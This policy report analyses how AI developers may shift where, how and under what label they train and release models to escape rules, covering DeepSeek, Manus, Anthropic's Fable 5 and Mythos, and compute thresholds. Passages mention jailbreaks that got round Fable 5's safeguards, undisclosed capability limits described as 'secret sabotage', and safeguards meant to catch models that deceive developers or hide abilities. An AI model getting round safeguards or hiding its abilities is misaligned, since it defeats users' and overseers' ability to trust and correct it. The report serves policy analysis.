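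American investment rules are a plausible reason for Manus's move to Singapore. Since January 2025 the United States has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that develop certain AI systems, and Manus had recently raised money from Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. But the move also made it easier to win foreign customers and to use American models that their developers do not offer in China. Manus clearly passes the movement test, but the evidence for why it moved is circumstantial.

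The American rules are meant to keep American money and expertise from helping China develop sensitive technology. Under the risk test, Manus's move to Singapore was close to compliance if its engineers and technology really left China, because the risk then fell, but it was arbitrage if most of the work continued in China under a Singapore address. The cuts to its Chinese staff suggest that the move was closer to compliance.

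Relocation could also affect access to chips, because the November 2026 rule depends on where a customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is located. BIS seems to have anticipated this, since the rule requires data centres to check whether anyone in China owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly.

Beijing's concern was the opposite of Washington's. After Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion, China's commerce ministry began to examine whether the sale complied with Chinese laws on technology exports and overseas investment. Manus had moved its headquarters out of China, but China could still review the sale because the founders had built the product there.

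## Case reports: open-weight releases

A company that rents chips in Malaysia still depends on a data centre that Washington can pressure. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, officials have much less control over the model. They can order the developer to shut down its chatbot and stop future releases, but downloaded copies keep working.

Publication also changes who has legal duties. If a bank in Rome downloads the model weights published by Larch, the invented developer, and runs them on its own servers, the bank is responsible under the GDPR for its customers' data, as it usually would be with an API. That can make the law easier to enforce if Larch is based outside Europe, since Italian officials have far more power over the bank than over a company overseas.

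Duties that concern the model itself don't transfer so easily. If Larch skips the safety tests that a law requires before release, the bank normally doesn't have to run them instead. Under the EU's AI Act, the bank would have to run them only in special cases, such as when it heavily retrains a systemic-risk model.

### DeepSeek in Italy

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. It published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model, and also offered a free chatbot. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* explains that chatbot users' text went to servers in China, but an organisation that ran the weights on its own computers sent nothing there.

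Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, according to the authority's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to immediately restrict its processing of Italians' data.

DeepSeek had withdrawn its app from Italian app stores the day before the order, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026). The order achieved little. According to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, people who had installed the app could still use it, and the website still worked. The authority wrote to an association of internet providers but had no power to make them block the service, although Italian law allows such blocks for illegal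 betting.

In 2023 the same authority issued a similar order to OpenAI, which responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. Longo argues that large American companies tend to comply in the end because they have European offices and earn a lot in Europe. DeepSeek had no European office and little to lose.

CEPS emphasises that DeepSeek's weights stayed freely downloadable throughout, including from Hugging Face, a widely used model-sharing website. This limited the order's effect, but it is poor evidence of regulatory arbitrage. DeepSeek published the weights before the authority acted, and a company that thinks European law doesn't apply to it has no reason to rearrange its business around that law.

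The case also largely fails the risk test. Italy acted to protect users' data, and running the weights locally keeps that data out of China. Other risks remain when the model runs locally. Cross-Border Data Forum's *DeepSeek* summarises work by legal scholar Theodore Christakis, who cites security researchers' findings that people can easily trick the model into ignoring its safeguards and that its answers favour the Chinese Communist Party's views. Techdirt adds that DeepSeek has not disclosed its training data, so the model may contain personal information that a user could extract.

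### Regulators turn to the app stores

CEPS counted 13 jurisdictions whose authorities investigated DeepSeek. South Korea halted new downloads of the app, but GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* noted that the website still worked. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, pointed out that Europeans could get the model through Hugging Face, but its *DeepSeek and data protection* (2025) only warned the public about the risks.

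The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek in May to withdraw its apps from Germany or make its data transfers lawful. When DeepSeek did neither, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Google said it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not replied by August, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*.

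Christakis, summarised in Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, thinks Berlin used the wrong tool, because its notice is not binding and only tells the platform about an allegation. He also doubts the allegation, because under EU guidelines a foreign company that collects data directly from Europeans is not making a "transfer". For companies that have no EU base and refuse to cooperate, he recommends a binding, appealable order as a last resort.

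Italy's competition authority had more success with a smaller demand. In April 2025 it opened a case about whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its chatbot could invent facts. That December it accepted DeepSeek's commitments to show a permanent warning in Italian, translate its terms and work on reducing errors. It probably helped that a warning banner costs little. PPC Land reports that a breach could bring a fine of up to €10 million. DeepSeek accepted these binding obligations less than a year after telling another Italian authority that European law did not apply to it.

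The Italian Competition Authority (2026) applied the commitments to DeepSeek's own websites and apps, so they do not bind a company that runs the weights itself. The authority also investigated Nova AI, a Turkish service that gives users access to several companies' models, including DeepSeek's, and Nova AI had to add its own warnings. Officials can therefore regulate a model's use even when they have no power over its developer, if they can reach a company that offers the model to the public.

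### Published technology in US export law

American export controls do not cover technology that is "published", meaning available to anyone. A developer may therefore put its weights online without an export licence, even though people in China can download them.

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have introduced the first American export controls on model weights, with an exemption for open weights. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Officials would normally have approved exports of their weights to 18 allied countries, counting the United States, and refused them elsewhere.

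The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced open one. This was sensible, because controlling a weaker model protects little when anyone can download a stronger one. But it meant that one company could have lifted the controls on its competitors' models by publishing its own. If Larch had published a model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, every closed model trained with less would have been exempt.

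Companies that built on open models would also have gained. Birch, the other invented company, could have trained Larch's 4 × 10^26 FLOP model further, using up to 10^26 FLOP, a quarter of the original amount, and exported the result as a closed model without a licence.

On paper, then, the rule favoured open release. Suppose an Indian developer had used American chips to train a closed model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The rule also covered models trained abroad on such chips, so the developer would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a data centre in Brazil, and would probably not have got one. It could have published the same weights for anyone to download, including in Brazil and China, without a licence.

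American developers had much less to gain from publishing their weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exception that let companies based in the United States and allied countries export their closed weights to most of the world. They could also sell API access abroad without exporting the weights. Publishing would have spared them a little paperwork, but they would have lost the exclusive right to sell the model. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with it, so this reasoning can't be tested against what they did.

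### Why developers open and close their models

Developers mostly give commercial reasons for publishing weights. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open models would keep Meta from depending on a competitor's platform, and that publishing cost Meta little because it did not sell access to its models. A year later he wrote that safety concerns would require Meta to be careful about what it released openly. Meta launched Muse Spark in 2026 without publishing its weights.

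After the success of DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history on open source. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019.

The timing of both changes is evidence against a legal motive. The EU's duties for general-purpose models, which partially exempt open-source models, began on 2 August 2025. Meta became less open after the exemption took effect. OpenAI published gpt-oss three days after the duties began, although releasing it four days earlier would have given the company until August 2027 to comply. A company choosing its release channel or date to reduce its EU obligations would probably have done the opposite in each case.

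Some developers call their models open without meeting the usual definition. In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) compared more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness, such as training data, documentation and licence. They found that many "open source" models offered little more than their weights, and accused many developers of withholding information about training data to evade scrutiny. Their comparison shows what developers withheld, but not why. The "open source" label also helps with marketing, and the survey came out before the EU exemption applied to anyone. The label alone would not qualify a developer for that exemption now.

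Chinese developers have other reasons to release open weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, both led by Republicans, published a joint investigation on 20 November. They call open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". State support helps developers charge low prices despite heavy losses. The committees are not neutral about China, and a simpler commercial explanation fits the same facts. A developer short of chips can win users abroad by letting them run the model on their own hardware.

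The committees also report that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such terms would probably disqualify a model from the EU's open-source exemption. Developers that adopt them seem to value the extra revenue more than the exemption.

### How widely American companies use Chinese models

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them could take six months, though it could replace most of the others more easily.

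Neither company had paid or contracted with a Chinese developer, so a rule that tracked payments or contracts would miss both. Users can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin, which makes it hard to tell how far Chinese models have spread.

Airbnb's use of Qwen is not arbitrage either. The company had said publicly that Qwen was "fast and cheap", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), and private American companies may legally use such models. The committees want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their 12 recommendations also include an American open-weight initiative and a record of the AI components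 in each product. This record would address the tracing problem, though it would depend on companies knowing where their suppliers' models came from.

### The gap between open and closed models

A rule that restrains only closed models achieves less as the gap between open and closed models narrows. CEPS cites the Stanford AI Index 2026, in which the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. Such votes are a weak guide to dangerous abilities, because most people don't ask chatbots to do dangerous things.

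Time is a more useful measure of the gap between open and closed models. Mahmood (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Most of the strongest Chinese models are open. CEPS estimates that open models lag closed ones by about six months.

The lag has been shorter in hacking. In June, CEPS's pessimistic scenario was that an open model would match Claude Mythos within 18 months. The House committees report that by September the Chinese company Zhipu had published a model that could build complete software exploits on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. US export restrictions on Zhipu do not stop Americans from downloading its weights.

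In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several large financial institutions in South Korea using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the committees. South Korea's 2025 halt on DeepSeek app downloads could not have prevented this, because the attacker did not need the app.

### Duties on hosting platforms

CEPS wants the EU to place duties on the hosting sites Hugging Face and GitHub because open models usually reach European users through them. It argues that the AI Act already covers foreign developers on paper, and that the problem is enforcing it when anyone can copy a model's files. Its main example is DeepSeek, but the investigations of DeepSeek concerned data protection and began before the AI Act's duties for model developers applied, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the Act would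 work.

There is some precedent for approaching intermediaries. When the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, took effect in December 2026, the Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reached users through their platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). But iPhone users get nearly all their apps from Apple's store, whereas model weights are ordinary files, and CEPS concedes that they spread through mirrors (copies on other websites) and torrents, which let users download files directly from one another.

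Whether copying defeats a platform's duty to remove a model depends on the harm the duty is meant to prevent. Removing a model from Hugging Face would probably put off many businesses, because a company like Airbnb wants a reliable source and a clear licence. That might be enough for a rule about documentation or copyright, but it would do less to stop a criminal, who needs only one copy and does not care where it comes from.

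Platform duties would also affect harmless models. Hugging Face hosts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen alone, according to a paper summarised on longform.social. If the platform had to check each one, it might remove many small research models to avoid trouble. Published weights let outsiders look for flaws that a developer missed or concealed, and researchers repeat one another's experiments. They also give businesses an alternative to a few large American suppliers. Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, sees "no disadvantages" in using Chinese open models to train his company's specialised ones, according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

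A duty limited to systemic-risk models would avoid most of that burden, because few open models would qualify. It would work best if the platform had to check that the developer had notified the Commission before accepting the upload, since mirrors can copy a file only after it is published. But a developer that expected a refusal could publish first on its own website or on a Chinese platform such as Alibaba's ModelScope. This would be displacement between hosts, and Europeans could still download the file.

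## Case reports: API-only access, restricted tiers and internal use

A developer that keeps its weights private can still cut off users' access, which gives officials a way to intervene. But the developer also decides who may use the model, what to call the release and whether to release the model at all. Those decisions can change which legal duties apply and how much outsiders learn about the model.

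### What each channel changes

Limiting an API to vetted customers removes few duties in the EU, California or New York. A preview label has no legal effect of its own in these places. It does affect voluntary practices, especially whether a company publishes a system card (a report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests).

Internal use leaves the widest gap, because most EU duties and California's public reports wait for a release.

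### One model in two tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks without human help. Britain's AI Security Institute ran it through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos completed 22 steps on average and the next best model completed 16, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS.

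Anthropic did not offer Mythos to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave 12 American technology and financial firms access so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. The programme grew quickly. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that about 40 more software companies joined, and that the US government then approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. Press reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any link. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a telecommunications firm soon after the government asked.

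On 9 June Anthropic launched the same underlying model as Fable 5 for everyone and as Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners, at the same price. Fable 5 had classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request. If a request seemed to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to distil the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions, and told users whenever it happened. But it had also limited Fable 5 in ways it did not disclose. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported a day after the launch that the company had reversed course after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

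### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic did not take them down by the deadline.

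At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, and some trusted partners and their staff, from the requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to tell officials about malicious activity, to look for security risks and fix them, and to contribute to standards for later models.

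The legal basis was new, because the Commerce Department had long held that remote access was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick's letter treated API access as a controlled release but did not identify what regulated technology the models were needed for. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. In June 2026 a Canadian needed an American licence to use Fable 5, while a Chinese company could still rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia without one.

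### Two different dangers

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic about the jailbreak.

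Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, nobody could release a new leading model. It said it supported government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

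Later tests supported Anthropic's position on the jailbreak. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists eight other models that produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but others can repeat them because the models are public. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. Anthropic still added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, which means harmless coding requests are also blocked more often.

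None of this addresses the government's other worry, about who could use Mythos, the restricted tier. Stronger safeguards on Fable 5, the public tier, could make jailbreaks harder but would not stop an unsuitable partner, such as a suspect telecommunications firm, from using Mythos.

Some observers suspected a third motive, the administration's existing dispute with Anthropic. In February it had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after Anthropic refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found no clear reason why the order covered only one developer. Others blamed Anthropic's own publicity. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a government will eventually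 believe you "if you describe your product as a munition".

### Where the users went

The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many companies' models. According to the blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), Anthropic's share of traffic there fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% in the last full week of June. The Chinese company Zhipu's share rose to 6.7%, partly because of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it released four days after the order. The post concludes that most of the share Anthropic lost went to Zhipu's models.

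The figures do not support a claim that strong. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that the order did not affect, lost 4.3 percentage points over the same fortnight, more than Anthropic's 3.1. GLM-5.2 was also new, cheap and good at coding, so it would have gained users anyway. Anthropic's traffic in late June was about 5.6 trillion tokens (word fragments) a week, which was lower than in the week Fable 5 launched but about a fifth higher than in the week before.

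Business spending data show a brief effect at most. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a news report, attributes a dip in Anthropic's revenue growth in June largely to the order and says growth has since rebounded. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, based on one company's card transactions, puts Anthropic at 48% of AI spending in June, just behind OpenAI, and at 68% in July. A single large payment can move these shares, so the shares are a weak guide to how many customers left. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which draws on a larger set of American businesses, found that 43.5% were paying Anthropic in July, 1.1 points more than in June. Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens they bought from Anthropic. Few businesses had come to depend on the model, since it had been on sale for three days before the order.

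The lasting change may be in how companies plan. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) reports that more companies were discussing open models as a fallback, particularly in Europe. Chen and Soni quote Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, who expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", with developers sending some requests to GLM-5.2 while keeping their American suppliers. The displacement Zhao describes would come from users of AI models rather than from an AI developer.

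### A rule that names its models

The June order applied to a named list rather than setting a threshold, so Anthropic could not have avoided it by training a slightly smaller model. Anthropic complied within five hours. A named list also does not require lawmakers to define danger, which they have struggled to do.

A rule that lists specific models can easily become outdated. Anthropic argued from the start that the risk remains if another company's model can do the same thing. Larch, the hypothetical developer, could also replace a listed model with a successor, and officials would need to decide whether the old letter covered it. The order's use of nationality created a different problem, because it was meant to exclude foreigners but also cut off every American.

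The order influenced companies that it did not cover. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration before release. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Kahn calls this a licensing regime that the government denies having, with rules that officials seem to invent as they go.

The letter named two models, but in practice the trigger was officials' judgement of capability. That judgement depends partly on what developers disclose, and Anthropic had warned the public about Mythos in unusual detail. The next developer therefore has a reason to describe its model more modestly. Doing so may help it avoid attention without making the model any safer, and outsiders would see no change.

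### Is a safety tier arbitrage?

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because criminals could use it for attacks. The restriction could count as arbitrage only if it also let the company avoid a stricter rule.

The EU's AI Act is the best candidate for such a rule. CMS's lawyers were unsure whether the Act covered Mythos in the spring, and thought Anthropic could probably invoke the exception for research and testing before a model reaches the market. That exception fits badly because partners were using the model to repair their own products. Anthropic would probably not need the exception if no partner was in the EU.

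The restriction certainly kept European officials from seeing the model. The European Commission asked for access for weeks without success. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that in May a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would obtain access if needed once its enforcement powers began in August. OpenAI offered the Commission its own cybersecurity model that month. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access around the end of May. CEPS objects that the EU should not have to ask a private American laboratory for permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure.

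Anthropic's behaviour in June is evidence against the idea that it restricted access to avoid EU regulation. It launched Fable 5 worldwide, and since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, the launch probably brought that model under the AI Act. A company trying to avoid the Act would have kept both versions out of Europe. Giving the strongest hacking abilities only to vetted defenders also lowers the risk of misuse rather than just moving it elsewhere, so the arrangement is closer to compliance than to arbitrage, although no rule required it.

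Anthropic also had commercial reasons, since scarcity attracts attention and the block on distillation protects the company from competitors as well as from misuse. A real safeguard does not become arbitrage because the developer also benefits from it commercially.

The same arrangement could become arbitrage under a different law. Suppose a country required outside safety tests only before public release, and Larch sold its untested model to 160 "trusted partners" that together employed two million people. If Larch checked only whether the partners could pay, almost anyone who wanted to misuse the model could get access to it. A long partner list is a warning sign, but how well the developer checks each partner matters more. Glasswing went from 12 organisations to well over 100 in about two months, and the dispute over the Korean firm shows how much depends on the quality of each check once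 a list is that long.

### Disputes over labels

Anthropic and the government disagreed over how dangerous a model was. In 2025 and early 2026, other developers faced complaints that a label had let them publish less about a model or protect it less.

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, without the model card (Google's name for a system card) that usually accompanies its releases. Google said the release was experimental and a card would follow. It published one in April, after the public already had access to the model. A preview label can honestly warn users that a product is unfinished, but it does not reduce the number of people exposed to the model's flaws.

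OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 that April without a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson saying the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI did have stronger models, but it also advertised GPT-4.1 as a clear improvement on its predecessor, GPT-4o, and reported that paid graders preferred the websites it built 80% of the time. When OpenAI later added the model to ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.96 out of 1 against jailbreaks written by people but only 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test, behind o3 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. These results would have been useful at launch, because a model can be easier to misuse even if it is less capable than a company's best.

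No law then required a system card in either case, so neither company avoided a legal duty. California's SB 53 has since replaced the companies' own idea of "frontier" with a compute threshold. Labels can still be disputed, however, because the law requires large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI breached SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Under OpenAI's framework, a "High" rating for cybersecurity calls for safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

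OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It argued that a High rating alone did not trigger the extra safeguards, which were needed only if the model could also act on its own over long periods. The safety report that OpenAI published with the model supports each side in part. In it, OpenAI describes the High rating as a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. But OpenAI also writes that GPT-5.3-Codex can take on long-running tasks and that the launch activates the safeguards associated with the rating. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case under the heading "Evading the rules".

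The allegation is unproven, and only California's attorney general can bring a case for penalties. It still illustrates a form of arbitrage that needs no change of jurisdiction, release channel or model. If a company may decide what its own framework means after it has built a model, it can interpret the framework in a way that narrows a duty. Vetted access raises a similar question. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework lists a trusted-access programme as one possible safeguard for a dangerous model. Such a programme can meet a safety duty, or it can make a risky release look careful.

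### Models that stay inside

Developers use their strongest models before anyone else does. On the day Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it reported that its protein designers had already used the model to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that the model had worked on a genomics project for over a week, mostly on its own. Developers also use such models to write software, including the software that trains the next model.

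Keeping a model in-house prevents outsiders from using it to, for example, attack a hospital. It does little to prevent the model from acting against its developer's wishes, because staff may give it access to the company's code, computers and research. The company may also rely on the model more heavily than any customer would. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards for large-scale internal use, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer or works against it. The Midas Project had found safeguards of this kind missing in February.

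Delay can therefore leave the most capable model with the least outside scrutiny. Suppose Larch finishes a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in January and releases it in October. For nine months California receives confidential summaries, but the public report is not due until release. Customers and independent researchers cannot test the model for flaws, and Larch may have no obligations under EU law if it has not committed to a European launch. By October Larch may have used the model to help build a stronger one, which is then also kept internal for months.

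Larch may have good reasons to wait, since safety testing takes time and a rushed release could be worse. The delay would count as arbitrage only if Larch kept using the model in ways the rule was meant to control while it postponed the review. Outsiders can seldom tell, because they usually learn when a company released a model but not when its staff began using it.

The June order restricted internal use only incidentally, based on employees' nationality. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic needed a licence to use Mythos 5, while an American colleague could have given it the same risky task without one.

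In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more direct rule in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. Because the wait would depend on how a model is used, a developer could not avoid it by postponing the public launch.

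The phrase "much stronger" is hard to apply. A developer that expected a 90-day wait could present one large advance as four small ones, and a single set of weights might improve through further training without clearly becoming a new model at any point. Later in November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring how well a model predicts text, which a company can check long before release. But that measure misses gains from reinforcement learning, so a developer could formally stay within a limit while its in-house model kept improving.

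## Which rule designs resist displacement

Suppose Country A's testing law, which Larch escaped by training abroad, covered only models trained at home, counted only the first training run, exempted published weights, and applied only once a developer opened a chatbot or API to the public. Larch could then avoid it with any of the four shifts. Lawmakers have enacted or proposed a fix for each gap, but each fix gives the rule a new boundary, which may be easier or harder to avoid than the old one.

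### Duties tied to sale

If Country A's law covered every model offered there, Larch would gain nothing by training in Country B. The EU and China already regulate this way, and the evidence that this stops the first shift is fairly good. Alibaba and ByteDance moved training abroad in response to American chip controls, which depend on where a chip goes. No developer appears to have done the same in response to a safety rule tied to sale. The comparison is imperfect, because losing access to the best chips hurts a developer far more than safety paperwork does.

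The boundary developers can now exploit is the border of the market. A developer can launch elsewhere first, as SpaceXAI did with Grok 4.5, or stay out. Defenders reply that a developer that stays out loses customers, and that the EU market is too large for most companies to give up. This argument is convincing for a company that earns a lot in Europe, but much less so for one that publishes its weights and earns its money elsewhere.

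Market duties also do not reach files that people have already copied. When DeepSeek told Italian officials that European law did not apply to it, anyone could already download its model. Duties on hosting sites and on companies that use such copies would do little to stop a criminal. Market duties are therefore weakest against the kind of harm California and New York wrote their laws to prevent.

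### Counting all the computation

A cumulative compute count adds later training to the first run, so a developer cannot stay below a threshold by splitting training into stages. The EU, California and New York all count this way.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) goes further and argues that counting only the training that led directly to the finished model would let developers omit much of their work, including discarded branches, which are versions they train for a while and then abandon. Suppose Larch spends 4 × 10^25 FLOP on a first stage, tries three continuations of 3 × 10^25 each and keeps the best. The training that led to the finished model took 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American states' threshold, but the whole project took 1.3 × 10^26, which is above it.

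A rule that counts all compute can treat identical models differently. If Birch chose the right continuation the first time, it could build the same model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the rule would cover Larch but not Birch. The paper also supports leaving openly available resources out of the count. If that includes published weights, a company that builds on someone else's open model starts its count at zero.

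A more basic problem is that the threshold may be in the wrong place. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in early December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer under California's law because of its other models, but the duties for individual models apply only to those above the threshold. Some of the Claude models may exceed it by California's method of counting, which includes reinforcement learning.

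Nothing suggests that Anthropic sized its models to avoid the law, and it publishes safety reports on them anyway. But if leading models are now trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, a fixed compute threshold can miss them even when developers aren't trying to avoid it.

### A threshold that officials can override

Under the EU's AI Act, training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. California considered a slower process. According to CSIS, an abandoned clause of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The legislature would then have had to pass another law to cover them.

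Designation makes stopping just short of a threshold less useful, but officials must first discover that a model is dangerous. If a developer publishes the weights on the first day and the Commission designates the model three months later, the developer takes on duties but nobody can recall the model. Small companies also complain that they cannot be sure in advance whether the rule will cover them.

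Defenders of thresholds can add a second trigger that is easy to count. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users, which would catch a small model that millions of people rely on. The combined test would still miss a small model that is dangerous even with few users, and nobody can count users before release.

The case for designation rests on reasoning and legal text. The Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August 2026, so there is little experience of how they respond to the threat of designation.

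### Capability tests

Under a capability trigger, a developer has extra duties once tests show that its model can do something dangerous, such as exploit software flaws without help. Training compute doesn't affect these duties, so a distilled model that can do the same things as its teacher brings the same duties. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests are more precise than compute, but they object that nobody can test a model before it exists, and officials need to know early which developers to watch.

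A test's result also depends on who runs it. A tester who tries a few prompts will probably find less than one who spends a month on the model, and a developer that would face new duties if its model scored high has little reason to spend the month. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as bioterrorism.

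Lawmakers have been reluctant to require outside evaluation of companies' models. California's legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. New York dropped a similar requirement, while Illinois kept one. The EU's voluntary code of practice requires outside evaluators, but it exempts a company if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if the company cannot find a suitable expert.

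Government testing is one option. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. But these agreements are voluntary, and in the dispute over Fable 5, officials and a developer drew opposite conclusions from the same jailbreak.

Capability thresholds and compute thresholds also age differently. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long they take skilled humans. On mostly software tasks, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if lawmakers took 18 months to revise a capability threshold, the length would double five times in the meantime, a 32-fold increase.

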